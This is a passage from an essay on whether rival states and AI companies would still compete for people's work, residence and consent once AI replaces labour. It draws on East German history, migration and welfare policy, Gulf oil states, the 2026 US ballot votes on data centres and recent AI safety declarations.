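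Under the bidding model, people's terms should then have got worse, because the government no longer had to match anyone's offer. People lost the freedom to leave, a large loss in itself, and border guards shot those who tried. The effect on their material terms was less simple. Social policy had come second to industrial growth before the Wall and did so for another decade, but in the 1970s it became much more generous. The government planned more than a million new flats, raised pensions and extended support for mothers. By the 1980s, it was spending over a fifth of its budget on keeping basic goods cheap.

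People who couldn't leave could still strike or riot. East German workers had risen up in 1953, and unrest in Poland in 1970 showed that it could happen again. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, urged Eastern Bloc governments to expand their social programmes. Obinger argues that the Berlin Wall itself added to the pressure, because a government that relies more on force also has to do more to keep people content. East Germany's economy couldn't sustain the spending, which contributed to the country's collapse.

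Around 1971 most East German pensioners lived below the poverty threshold. From 1964 the government let them visit relatives in the West, and it had little reason to mind if they stayed, since West Germany would then have to support them. The Wall was mainly meant to keep in people who could work. In the bidding model, a pensioner's value to the state was negative, so it paid her badly and let her leave. If labour-replacing AI made most adults as unnecessary to the economy as pensioners were, a government might let them leave too, but other countries might not let them in as West Germany did.

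Hirschman found that exit weakened voice for most of East Germany's history, but that the two worked together in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Their departure showed that the government was losing control. It also alarmed loyal citizens who wanted to stay, and some of them began to protest. Pfaff (2006) develops this interaction into a broader theory of collective action in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*. When people leave, those who remain learn how widespread the discontent is, but they also lose friends and neighbours who might have protested with them.

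The protesters also needed the government to hold its fire. Soviet troops had crushed the uprising of 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers assembled there let them pass. A month later the Wall opened. East Germans got free elections in March 1990 and joined West Germany that October.

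### What gave people their leverage

In each case where people gained, rulers or employers feared losing something. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each source of leverage mattered.

| Case | Work | Military service | Capacity to revolt | Approval abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after the Black Death | Main source | Little | Some, as in the revolt of 1381 | None |
| Reforms after 1917 | Some, through strikes | Some, since soldiers might join a revolt | Main source | Little |
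| Cold War welfare states | Some | Some | Main source in the East; votes mattered more in the West | Some |
| American desegregation | Little | Some, especially in 1948 | Some, through mass protest | Main source for the government's brief |
| East Germany | Main source before 1961 | Little | Main source after 1961 | Some |

AI could weaken the first three. Armies have given states a reason to look after people even in peacetime. Obinger and Schmitt note that military worries about the health of young men helped bring about health insurance in the late nineteenth century, and that British politicians later tried to reduce infant deaths partly to maintain the empire. Autonomous weapons would weaken that reason. A government with enough of them also wouldn't have to worry about whether its soldiers would shoot, as East Germany's government had to in Leipzig.

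Votes and approval abroad depend less on what people can produce, so they are more likely to still matter in a world where machines do the work. Desegregation is therefore the most encouraging of the five cases for that world. But approval abroad worked alongside a long legal campaign, Black votes and mass protest, and it changed the law more than it changed the schools.

Gains could also outlast the leverage that won them, as Norway's eight-hour day did. But writing a gain into law didn't always preserve it. Russian peasants had a legal right to move until the government took it away, and they had no vote to defend it with.

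## Will states still want residents whose work they do not need?

States will probably still want some residents whose work they do not need, but mainly those who bring money. Governments already compete hard to attract people with rare talent or wealth they can take with them. They admit most others to fill particular jobs, and they spend large sums keeping out people they have no job for.

### Competing for talent

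American employers hire skilled foreigners mainly through the H-1B visa. It usually cost them a few thousand dollars until September 2025, when President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment with each new petition, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025).

The government isn't currently collecting the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. In June 2026 a judge in Boston struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised (Casey, *Trump's $100,000 visa fee is dead in one court*, 2026), and a second judge blocked it on 30 September (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). The administration has still extended the policy to September 2027 and is preparing a permanent replacement. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, which is 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced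 American degrees.

If a worker stays for the usual maximum of six years, the $100,000 fee comes to about $17,000 a year. In the bidding model, this reduces what an American employer can offer her and may mean she isn't worth hiring. Employers had made only 85 payments by June, according to Fox News' *Federal judge strikes down Trump’s $100K H-1B visa fee*. The fee applied to workers coming from abroad, and many employers presumably waited for the courts, so the count understates demand. But it suggests that few foreign workers are worth an extra $100,000 to the company that wants them. The 20 states that sued were worried about hiring doctors and teachers, whose employers can't pay as easily as a technology company.

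The Department of Homeland Security defended the policy partly by saying that foreigners take American jobs and "burden our welfare system". If there were no jobs to take, the complaint about jobs would no longer apply, but the one about welfare would apply to almost every migrant without private means.

China has tried to attract some of the people America is deterring. Its K visa, which took effect in October 2025, is for young scientists and engineers. Unlike most Chinese visas, it doesn't require an employer in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists*. But youth unemployment had just reached 18.9%, and many Chinese people objected to inviting more competitors for jobs. The *People's Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, replied that the visa "should not be equated with immigration", ABC17 News reported. More than two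 months after the launch, embassies hadn't explained how to apply, according to QOSHE's *Not China’s H-1B* (2025).

More foreigners wanted to work in China by September 2026, but Loo (2026) found in *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?* that few jobs were open to them. China is also still losing the contest for AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way. China issued only 711,000 residence permits to foreigners in 2023, equal to 0.05% of its population, according to The Diplomat (2025).

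A government that wants talent can still face resistance from its own citizens when jobs are scarce, and labour-replacing AI would make jobs scarce almost everywhere.

Other countries are also recruiting skilled foreigners. South Korea is making it easier for foreign technology workers to qualify for visas and has dropped a basic language requirement for its top visa, according to The Straits Times' *Foreign tech workers to get easier visa screening in South Korea* (2026). The European Union launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025, with €500 million to attract researchers by the end of 2027. That is about 1% of what the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spends in a year. Aix-Marseille University in France received roughly 300 applications when it offered about 20 places to scientists leaving the United States.

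The EU is much less keen on most other migrants. In June 2026 it began applying asylum rules that let border officials more quickly reject applicants from countries whose citizens rarely qualify.

Drago and Laine expect AI to overtake even star researchers. If it does, states might still want to attract a few famous scientists for their prestige, but they would need some other reason to want the rest.

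### Residence for sale

On the day he announced the H-1B payment, Trump ordered the creation of a "gold card", which offers US residence to people who give the government $1 million. Several other countries sell residence, usually for an investment. The table shows how their terms have changed.

| Country | What the buyer provides | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A $1 million gift | Opened in December 2025 |
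| New Zealand | An investment of at least NZ$5 million | Eased in April 2025, when it dropped an English test |
| Greece | Property worth €400,000 to €800,000 in most cases | Raised its prices in 2024 |
| Portugal | €500,000 in an investment fund, among other options | Stopped accepting homes in 2023 |
| Spain | Previously, property worth €500,000 | Closed in April 2025 |
| Malta | Previously, €600,000 or more for citizenship | Closed in 2025 after losing in the EU's highest court |

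These schemes are good evidence that states can want residents who do no work. A retired investor can be very valuable to a country that taxes her spending or needs her capital. But European governments have found that these investors are unpopular. Spain's government blamed its scheme for making homes less affordable, although visa holders made up a small part of the market.

States can also change the terms they offer rich people. Many bought residence in Portugal expecting to be able to apply for citizenship after five years. In October 2025, Portugal's parliament voted to make most foreigners wait ten years.

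### The case that ordinary people lose their appeal

Rudolf Laine argues that states admit immigrants mainly for their economic contribution. People with neither money nor rare talent contribute mainly by working, so AI that replaces labour would remove most of the reason to admit them. Having fewer countries to move to would also weaken their position at home.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten) gives a geopolitical version of the intelligence curse. Powerful countries have needed educated people with considerable freedom, who then demand democracy and a share of the wealth. With cheap AI labour, a government could compete just as fiercely with its rivals without them.

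Alexander gives several reasons why the result might still be good. He thinks it is pretty likely that governments would step in, since voters who now oppose wealth taxes might change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed billionaires. He also imagines billionaires ruling separate colony planets and competing for subjects by offering better living conditions. Since nobody would need these subjects' work, the billionaires would have to want them for some other reason, such as the prestige of ruling a populous planet.

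The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that the politics of immigration will get much worse. Today, a migrant who comes to work can help both herself and the country she moves to. If she comes to live on benefits, existing residents have to give something up, and she can't vote for politicians who would make them do so. Americans who favour immigration often point out that immigrants use less social assistance than natives, but that argument wouldn't help them if immigrants could no longer support themselves by working. The essay predicts that some highly skilled people, and perhaps care workers, will remain welcome.

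### Do states cut benefits to keep claimants away?

In September 2015, the Danish government bought advertisements in Lebanese newspapers to tell refugees that it was cutting benefits for new arrivals by up to half. States normally advertise to attract people, but a state that expects to lose money on newcomers does better by publicizing its drawbacks.

Denmark had some reason to think this would work. In 2002 it had cut benefits for immigrants from outside the EU by about 50%, but not for Danes. It later repealed the cut and then brought it back. In *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (2020), Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven used these changes to test whether benefits attract migrants. They found that the first cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, and that the repeal reversed the effect almost exactly. They estimate that a 10% cut in benefits reduces migration by about 13%.

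Some of those people probably went to other European countries instead, which gives those countries a reason to cut benefits too. The cut pushed some of the refugees who still came to Denmark into jobs, but Andersen, Dustmann and Landersø found that most of this effect faded and that crime rose. With labour-replacing AI, there would be few jobs for them to take.

Competition of this kind can also hurt people who never move. Suppose a state pays 100,000 poor residents $10,000 a year each, and its voters are willing to spend another $100 million to raise this to $11,000. If the higher benefit would also attract 5,000 claimants from elsewhere, costing a further $55 million, the state may leave the benefit at $10,000.

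American states were in roughly this position after 1969, when the Supreme Court stopped them from making new residents wait a year for welfare. Between 1970 and 1996, the typical state's cash benefit for poor families lost about half its value after inflation. *Do States Play Welfare Games?* (Figlio, Kolpin and Reid, 1999) found that states responded more strongly to cuts in their neighbours' benefits than to increases.

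It is hard to know how much of the decline competition caused. States mostly let inflation reduce the benefit, which is easier than voting for a cut, and the fall in support for welfare had other causes too. Studies of poor American families have generally found that few moved to get higher benefits, so politicians may have been reacting to a mostly imagined threat.

Denmark could cut benefits for newcomers alone, while American states had to treat newcomers and existing residents the same. Equal treatment protected loyal customers in British insurance because insurers wanted to attract the people who might switch. It had the opposite effect in American states, because a state that doesn't want newcomers has a reason to offer everyone less if it must treat them all equally. Letting a government treat foreigners worse may therefore protect its poor citizens, but it harms the foreigners.

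### People in poor countries

Most people live in countries that could not easily replace lost wages with benefits. The Argument points out that nearly every country that has become rich since Britain began by making clothes or something similar, because simple factories can use cheap, unskilled labour. Poor countries sold these goods to rich ones and learned to make more complicated things. The factories compete on price, so they will lose their advantage once robots can make the same goods for less.

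Emigration would get harder at the same time. The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times what rich countries gave in official aid. Most of that money came from wages. If migrants' work lost its value, their families at home would lose income even if no migrants were deported.

Minerals and other natural resources would still sell. But automated mines would need few local workers, so the money would go to whoever controls the government and can grant mining rights. The Argument raises the concern that this would make a successful coup enormously profitable and leave everyone else with nothing.

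The essay also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which AI makes expertise, education and medical advice very cheap and poor countries use it to produce things for their own people. A reader replied that villagers could pool their money for a robot and use its earnings to buy more. That could work well where they have land and energy, and where the government doesn't take the robots. Villagers who did this would also have something to tax, so other places might start to want them.

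### States that already support people who don't work

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and, above all, the elderly. Rich countries spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions alone.

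Trammell and Ho explain how such a system could survive even if the people who receive the money had no economic power. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, partly because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. As long as most of the rich expect the rest to go along with this, nobody gains by dropping out. But a shock, or a new agreement among the rich, could change those expectations and end the system.

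Pensions are good evidence that democracies can support people whose work they don't need. They are much weaker evidence that competition between states would make them do so, since no country has to outbid its neighbours to keep most of its pensioners. Pensions have political support because old people vote in large numbers, many feel that they paid for their pensions while they worked, and younger voters expect to be old one day. Someone who never had a job could still vote, but she would find it harder to persuade others that she had earned an income.

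A state's generous support for its own old people also does little for old people from other countries. A country that pays its citizens good pensions doesn't usually offer them to 70-year-olds who have just arrived.

### Income that moves with its owner

Several countries compete for foreign pensioners, as long as someone else pays the pension. Panama offers residence to foreigners with a lifetime pension of at least $1,000 a month. Italy charges foreign pensioners who move to small southern towns only 7% tax on their foreign income for up to ten years. East Germany, by contrast, let its own pensioners leave because West Germany would have to support them.

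Suppose a woman lives on $40,000 a year. Her state collects $6,000 of it through taxes on her income and purchases, and spends $4,000 on services for her. Whether states want her depends on where the $40,000 comes from.

| Source of her income | Another state's gain if she arrives | Her own state's gain if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that she owns | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| A basic income that stops when she leaves | −$4,000 | $38,000 |
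| A basic income that her state still pays when she is abroad | $2,000 | −$2,000 |

If she owns shares, her dividends continue wherever she lives. Another state could gain $2,000 a year by attracting her, and her own state would lose the same amount, so both have a reason to treat her well. If she receives an ordinary basic income instead, her own state pays her $40,000 and gets $6,000 back in tax. It would save $38,000 by letting her go, while the other state would pay for the services she uses and get nothing in return, so neither has a financial reason to want her.

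A basic income that a person keeps when she moves abroad works as well as shares, as long as her state keeps paying it. Governments are tempted to spend less on people who have left. Britain, for example, pays state pensions to people who retire to Canada or Australia but doesn't give them the annual increases.

Trammell and Ho compare basic income with two ways of giving people the benefit of owning capital. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on behalf of everyone, while under "universal basic capital" each person owns shares individually. Trammell and Ho are mainly concerned with who controls the companies, and they note that individual shareholders keep their dividends even if a company moves abroad. Individual ownership also matters for migration, because a shareholder who moves can keep her shares, while a citizen usually can't take her part of a national fund with her. Alaska, for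 example, pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but people who move away for good lose it.

Owning shares gives limited protection. Even if another state offered her the whole $2,000, it might not cover the cost of moving. The capital needed is also large. At a 4% return, an income of $40,000 requires $1 million. The United States is giving children born from 2025 to 2028 investment accounts with $1,000 each, which would yield $40 a year at that rate before any growth.

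Another state could also tax a resident's income before it reaches her. The United States normally withholds 30% of the dividends its companies pay to foreigners, or often 15% under tax treaties. If most of the world's profits came from a few countries with large AI companies, those countries could raise such taxes on shareholders who had no vote there. States that pay pensions can object to tax competition too. When Portugal let foreign pensioners live there without paying tax on their pensions, Finland and Sweden cancelled their tax treaties with Portugal so that they could tax the pensions themselves.

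Trammell and Ho discuss a more drastic way to make ownership secure, partly to illustrate the principle. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a switch to turn it off. That would give citizens something like workers' ability to strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building off switches into important infrastructure would be very risky.

### Why some oil states spend on their people

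Oil states are the nearest existing test of how governments treat people whose work they don't need. In 1970, Oman had around 10 kilometres of paved road and three modern schools, with about 900 pupils, all boys. Roughly one child in five died before age five. Oil exports had begun in 1967, but the sultan, Said bin Taimur, spent little of the money on the population. His son Qaboos overthrew him in July 1970 and built hundreds of schools within a decade, along with clinics and roads. Today about one Omani child in a hundred dies before age five.

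Equatorial Guinea had its own oil boom from the 1990s. By 2008 its income per head was, on paper, broadly similar to Oman's. But in recent years around seven or eight of every hundred children have died before age five. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported in *Manna from Heaven?* that the government spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, and about 80% on large construction projects.

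In *From Rents to Welfare*, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers with oil money spend it on the population when they fear a movement that could overthrow the whole system. Oman faced such a threat in its southern region of Dhofar, where a rebellion had grown into a Marxist movement that wanted to topple the Gulf monarchies and had support from South Yemen, China and the Soviet Union. Qaboos needed ordinary Omanis to stay out of it. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have mostly had to worry about coups by relatives, officers and mercenaries, whom they can pay or imprison without spending money on schools for the population.

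Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world by comparing welfare after a threat appeared with an estimate of what it would have been without the threat. Welfare improved only where both the country had oil and the rebels wanted to take over the central government. Rulers without oil couldn't afford to improve welfare in response. Rebels who wanted independence for one region didn't have the same effect, probably because a ruler can fight or bribe a region without improving life for everyone.

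Rivalry between states helped Omanis because it made a revolt at home more dangerous to the sultan, not because South Yemen or China wanted them as residents. Moscow's support for revolutionaries had helped Norwegian workers in much the same way. A government with reliable surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear from a rebellion like the one in Dhofar. But Oman's spending continued after that rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, and protests still got results decades later. In 2011, during the Arab Spring, Qaboos responded to demonstrations by promising 50,000 new government jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work.

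### Residents without a share in the oil

The Gulf states have also attracted foreigners on a scale few other countries have matched. Close to 90% of the people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are foreigners. Most came to work, and they usually lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. If AI replaced their labour, most of them would presumably have to leave.

Foreigners with money or rare skills get better terms. The UAE offers a renewable ten-year "golden visa" to people who own property worth about $545,000, as well as to some scientists, doctors and other specialists. Saudi Arabia sells permanent residence for about $213,000. In 2021 the UAE also began to allow citizenship for selected investors and professionals, but they can't apply for it. A royal court or senior officials must nominate them.

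The reluctance makes sense for a state that shares out money its citizens didn't earn. Suppose it divides oil income *R* equally among *N* citizens. If it admits a new citizen who adds *t* to public revenue after the cost of her services, each citizen's share changes from *R*/*N* to (*R* + *t*)/(*N* + 1). The existing citizens gain only if *t* is greater than *R*/*N*, the payment each of them already receives.

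If a state divides $30 billion equally among a million citizens, each gets $30,000. A newcomer who adds $5,000 to the total would cost the existing citizens a combined $25,000 if she became a citizen and took a share. If she stayed a foreigner with no share, they would gain $5,000, so their best policy is to let her in but never make her a citizen.

A country made rich by AI would have an incentive to restrict citizenship, and that incentive would grow with its income. If each citizen received $100,000, a newcomer would have to contribute more than that for existing citizens to gain by admitting them as an equal. Greater wealth might make countries more generous to outsiders, since they could give away more without noticing, but it would also give citizens more to lose by sharing their status.

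Democracies have also been tempted to favor long-term residents over newcomers. Alaska originally planned to pay larger oil dividends to people who had lived there longer, at $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan in 1982, so newcomers who meet the residence rules get the same dividend as everyone else. But countries have no comparable duty to let foreigners become citizens.

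The same sums also give citizens a reason to want fewer fellow citizens. Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government says it is correcting fraud and other breaches of the law, and saving money may not be its main motive. But people who lose their citizenship can also lose access to state jobs and benefits, and they own no shares in the oil that they could keep.

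## Does rivalry make governments and AI companies seek public consent?

Rivalry makes governments and AI companies seek public consent mainly where the public has the power to refuse. It can also give anyone who can overrule the public a reason to do so. The fight over data centres in the United States shows both effects.

### What consent is worth

A government or company has legitimacy when people accept that it has a right to do what it is doing. Legitimacy saves money because people who think a tax is fair mostly pay it without being forced to, and customers who trust a company need less persuading to buy from it. Mining and energy companies call a community's continuing acceptance of a project a "social license". Gioino (2026) explains in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that no zoning board can grant this license, but a company that loses it faces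 stalled permits, lawsuits and officials looking for reasons to say no.

An AI company could need people's consent even if machines did all the building. It would still need land, water and electricity, so people who can withhold them would have some leverage.

Suppose a data centre would earn $1 billion a year, and local opposition would delay it by six months. The delay would cost the company $500 million, so in a town of 10,000 households it could pay each household up to $50,000 for its agreement. If the company could build in another town for an extra $200 million, it would pay each household at most $20,000. If $10 million of lobbying would persuade the state government to take the decision away from the town, the company would pay each household at most $1,000.

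Now suppose a rival would win many of the company's customers during the delay, doubling the cost of the delay to $1 billion. If the company can't build elsewhere and nobody can overrule the town, each household's agreement is worth up to $100,000 to the company. If lobbying still works, each agreement is worth $1,000, the same as before. The rival therefore makes consent more valuable to the company only when the company can't get around a refusal.

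Whether rival states seek public consent also depends on what they are competing over. Public approval helps a government win a contest over who treats people better, as the Cold War partly was, but a public that can say no slows it down in a race to build fastest.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states that day, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. The table follows the breakdown in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for the election website Ballotpedia.

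| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Voters approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Voters approved other rules, such as zoning or a public vote on large projects | 5 |
| Voters approved a non-binding statement against data centres | 2 |
| Voters rejected a non-binding statement in favour of them | 7 |
| Voters rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
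| Voters rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Electricity bills were the most common complaint. Mahoney overstates the results by describing all of them except Harwood's as bans or halts, since only 20 measures imposed a ban or pause and nine of the 40 were non-binding. In Hubbard, Ohio, 76% voted for a ban, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300-megawatt project is dead.

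Gioino thinks voters were setting new terms for data centres rather than refusing them. Perry, Ohio, fits this reading, because 87% of its voters chose to require financial guarantees from large developers that want tax breaks. But many people may not be bargaining at all. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that in an October poll of 2,500 registered voters, a majority said they would refuse any one-time payment for a data centre near them. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000.

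The poll probably overstates how many people would turn down a real cheque, because it is easy to refuse hypothetical money. However, when a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, some compared the offer to a bribe. Offering money can damage legitimacy if people think they are being paid to keep quiet about a harm.

Rivalry between political parties seems to have given opponents of data centres much of their influence. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted data centres but paused new grid connections for them in August. His Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and she won the election (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much data centres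 affected the vote, but politicians in both parties acted as if the effect was large.

### What companies have offered

Companies began improving their offers before the vote. In October, Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more information about how much energy and water its data centres use (Levy and Huamani, 2026, *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*). Amazon, Microsoft and Google also said they had stopped making local officials sign non-disclosure agreements. Under these agreements, residents sometimes learned of a project only when it appeared on a local board's agenda for a vote.

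Two days after the election, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid infrastructure of the campuses it owns and operates, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins so that other electricity customers don't have to pay if it cancels a project. OpenAI added tens of millions of dollars for school lunches, parks, emergency services and other local needs, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026). Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities with data centres.

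OpenAI told Gioino that it had been preparing the compact for months and that most of the compact described what the company was already doing. The vote therefore didn't cause the compact, though OpenAI could anticipate the vote.

It is less clear whether these offers will last. A company needs a town's goodwill much less once its data centre is running. Curi cites an October report from Senator Elizabeth Warren, which found that large technology companies weren't covering the full infrastructure costs of their data centres and were still seeking billions in tax breaks. Some newly elected state leaders want binding agreements instead of pledges. A financial guarantee is more durable than most pledges because the company commits the money before it gets what it wants.

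Competition may also produce too little good behaviour, because AI companies partly share a reputation. If residents distrust data centres in general, a company that pays its full costs improves opinion of its rivals too, while a company that cuts corners makes permits harder for everyone to get. Each company then has a reason to let the others spend the money. A law setting the same minimum terms for all of them would solve this problem, and the more responsible companies might welcome it.

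### Where the projects went

Local opposition has stopped some projects, at least in the places where companies first planned them. A $10 billion data centre is no longer planned for Delhi Township in Michigan (Roth, 2026, *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project*). Amazon dropped four data centres in Northern Virginia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. In July, Huff (2026) reported in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* that a developer had cancelled a project in East Texas and blamed Abbott's tougher stance on rural data centres.

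A cancelled project may reappear where people find it harder to refuse. Kump's newsletter article *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026) gives the example of Boulder City, Nevada. In May the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June a federal agency approved one on federal land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. In November the city's voters refused to allow data centres on another piece of land, but they cannot vote on data centres on federal land.

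A 2025 West Virginia law removed the local veto by exempting state-certified data centres from county and municipal rules on matters such as zoning and noise. Other places accept data centres because they need the money. Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. In an Associated Press survey, support for a local data centre was highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the last three are among the poorest states in the country.

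Kump acknowledges that Richland Parish may have made a good decision. A poor county can gain more from a data centre than a rich one, because the same tax revenue matters more to it. But it also has worse alternatives, so a company can win its consent with a smaller offer.

These cases all began before the November vote, and the month since then is too short to show how it will affect where companies build. The research firm Cleanview estimates that about 40% of planned American capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, which means many companies will at least have to consider moving. Google has booked a rocket launch for early 2029 to test AI chips in orbit, where they would face no local opposition.

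### The race with China

The Trump administration released its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, on the same day as the federal order that speeds up permits for data centres, including those on public land. West Virginia was presumably competing with other American states for investment, while the federal government was thinking about other countries, above all China.

Politicians have cited the race with China most directly to oppose state laws on AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that heavy regulation would help China win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

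In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The order said that the United States was in a race with adversaries, and that American companies had to be free from cumbersome regulation to win. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave most state rules on data centre infrastructure in place. So even a government that strongly believed in the race was wary of confronting local opposition to data centres. By October 2026, Trump was suggesting that companies pay residents near data centres a "dividend".

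Companies also cite the race when they ask for consent. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which announced the compact, says one reason to build more in the United States is to keep the country "at the forefront of the technology".

A government can reasonably argue for sometimes overruling a town that refuses a data centre. Most people want the benefits of AI but would rather have the data centre somewhere else, so if every town can refuse, the country may build less than its people want. If China would then gain a dangerous lead, the refusals would harm everyone. This argument supports building somewhere, but it doesn't justify treating the people who live there badly. A government that thinks a data centre is vital to national security can afford to pay the people living near it well. The argument is also easy to overuse, because it is very hard to check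 whether a delay in one town would make any difference to the race.

### Who should be in charge of AI?

AI leaders also compete for public approval by saying that people should stay in control. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

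Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control but change little about what they build. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

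These statements aren't binding. Any company can say that it wants people in charge, so the public can't tell from such statements which company would give up revenue to keep people in charge. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Outsiders can test to some extent whether the models behave this way, but Anthropic could change its training.

The dispute suggests that AI companies care what the public thinks. According to Mills, some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions over to AI because they fear it feeds the backlash against AI. That fear could lead them to automate fewer decisions, or just to talk less about automating them.

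Amodei has also said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. A democratic government might then let weapons make decisions that its citizens want people to make, because its rival had already done so.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, several governments and AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

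The developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut down models they control. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, so a company that broke its commitments would mainly risk embarrassment.

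According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), one aim of the independent testing is to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". In other words, the signatories want public acceptance partly because it helps companies sell. But the declaration doesn't give the public a say in any decision. The most useful part for ordinary people may be the promise to publish test results in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

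Rivalry helps explain why the promises are weak. If OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted strict limits while Google and Meta stayed out, they would have risked falling behind. A law can avoid this risk by binding all of them. California passed one in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they break it. In his December order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

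### Approval in other countries

The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI, but they mostly approach governments and companies rather than the public. In July 2025, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. The same month, China proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. A government that doesn't face real elections can accept either offer without asking its people.

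Foreign aid provides better evidence that great powers can win over ordinary people. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler, 2022) combined surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of American and Chinese aid projects. American aid seemed to increase support for the United States among people living near the projects, while Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it.

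In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, and tried to shut down most of Voice of America, which broadcasts to foreign audiences. It would probably have protected this advantage if it were competing hard with China for foreigners' approval. China has meanwhile let citizens of dozens of countries visit without a visa, and its companies give away some of the best open-weight models. Both reach people directly, though the companies may care more about future customers than about what foreigners think of China.

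## What geopolitical changes would end the competition for people?

States would stop competing for people if one country became so rich that no other could match its offers, or if people could no longer move between countries. Rulers could also agree not to compete, much as companies can. The table lists five ways the competition could end and the conditions each would mainly remove.

| Change | Condition it mainly removes | Position in late 2026 |
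|---|---|---|
| One country outgrows the rest | A rival bidder able to match its terms | The largest economy, the United States, produces about a quarter of world output |
| A state merges its AI companies | Rival bidders for users and AI researchers | Some people propose nationalisation; actual policies are looser |
| Two blocs close their borders | A way out | China restricts foreign travel by some AI specialists |
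| Rulers return each other's exiles | A way out, and an offer that lasts | Dictatorships have done this before |
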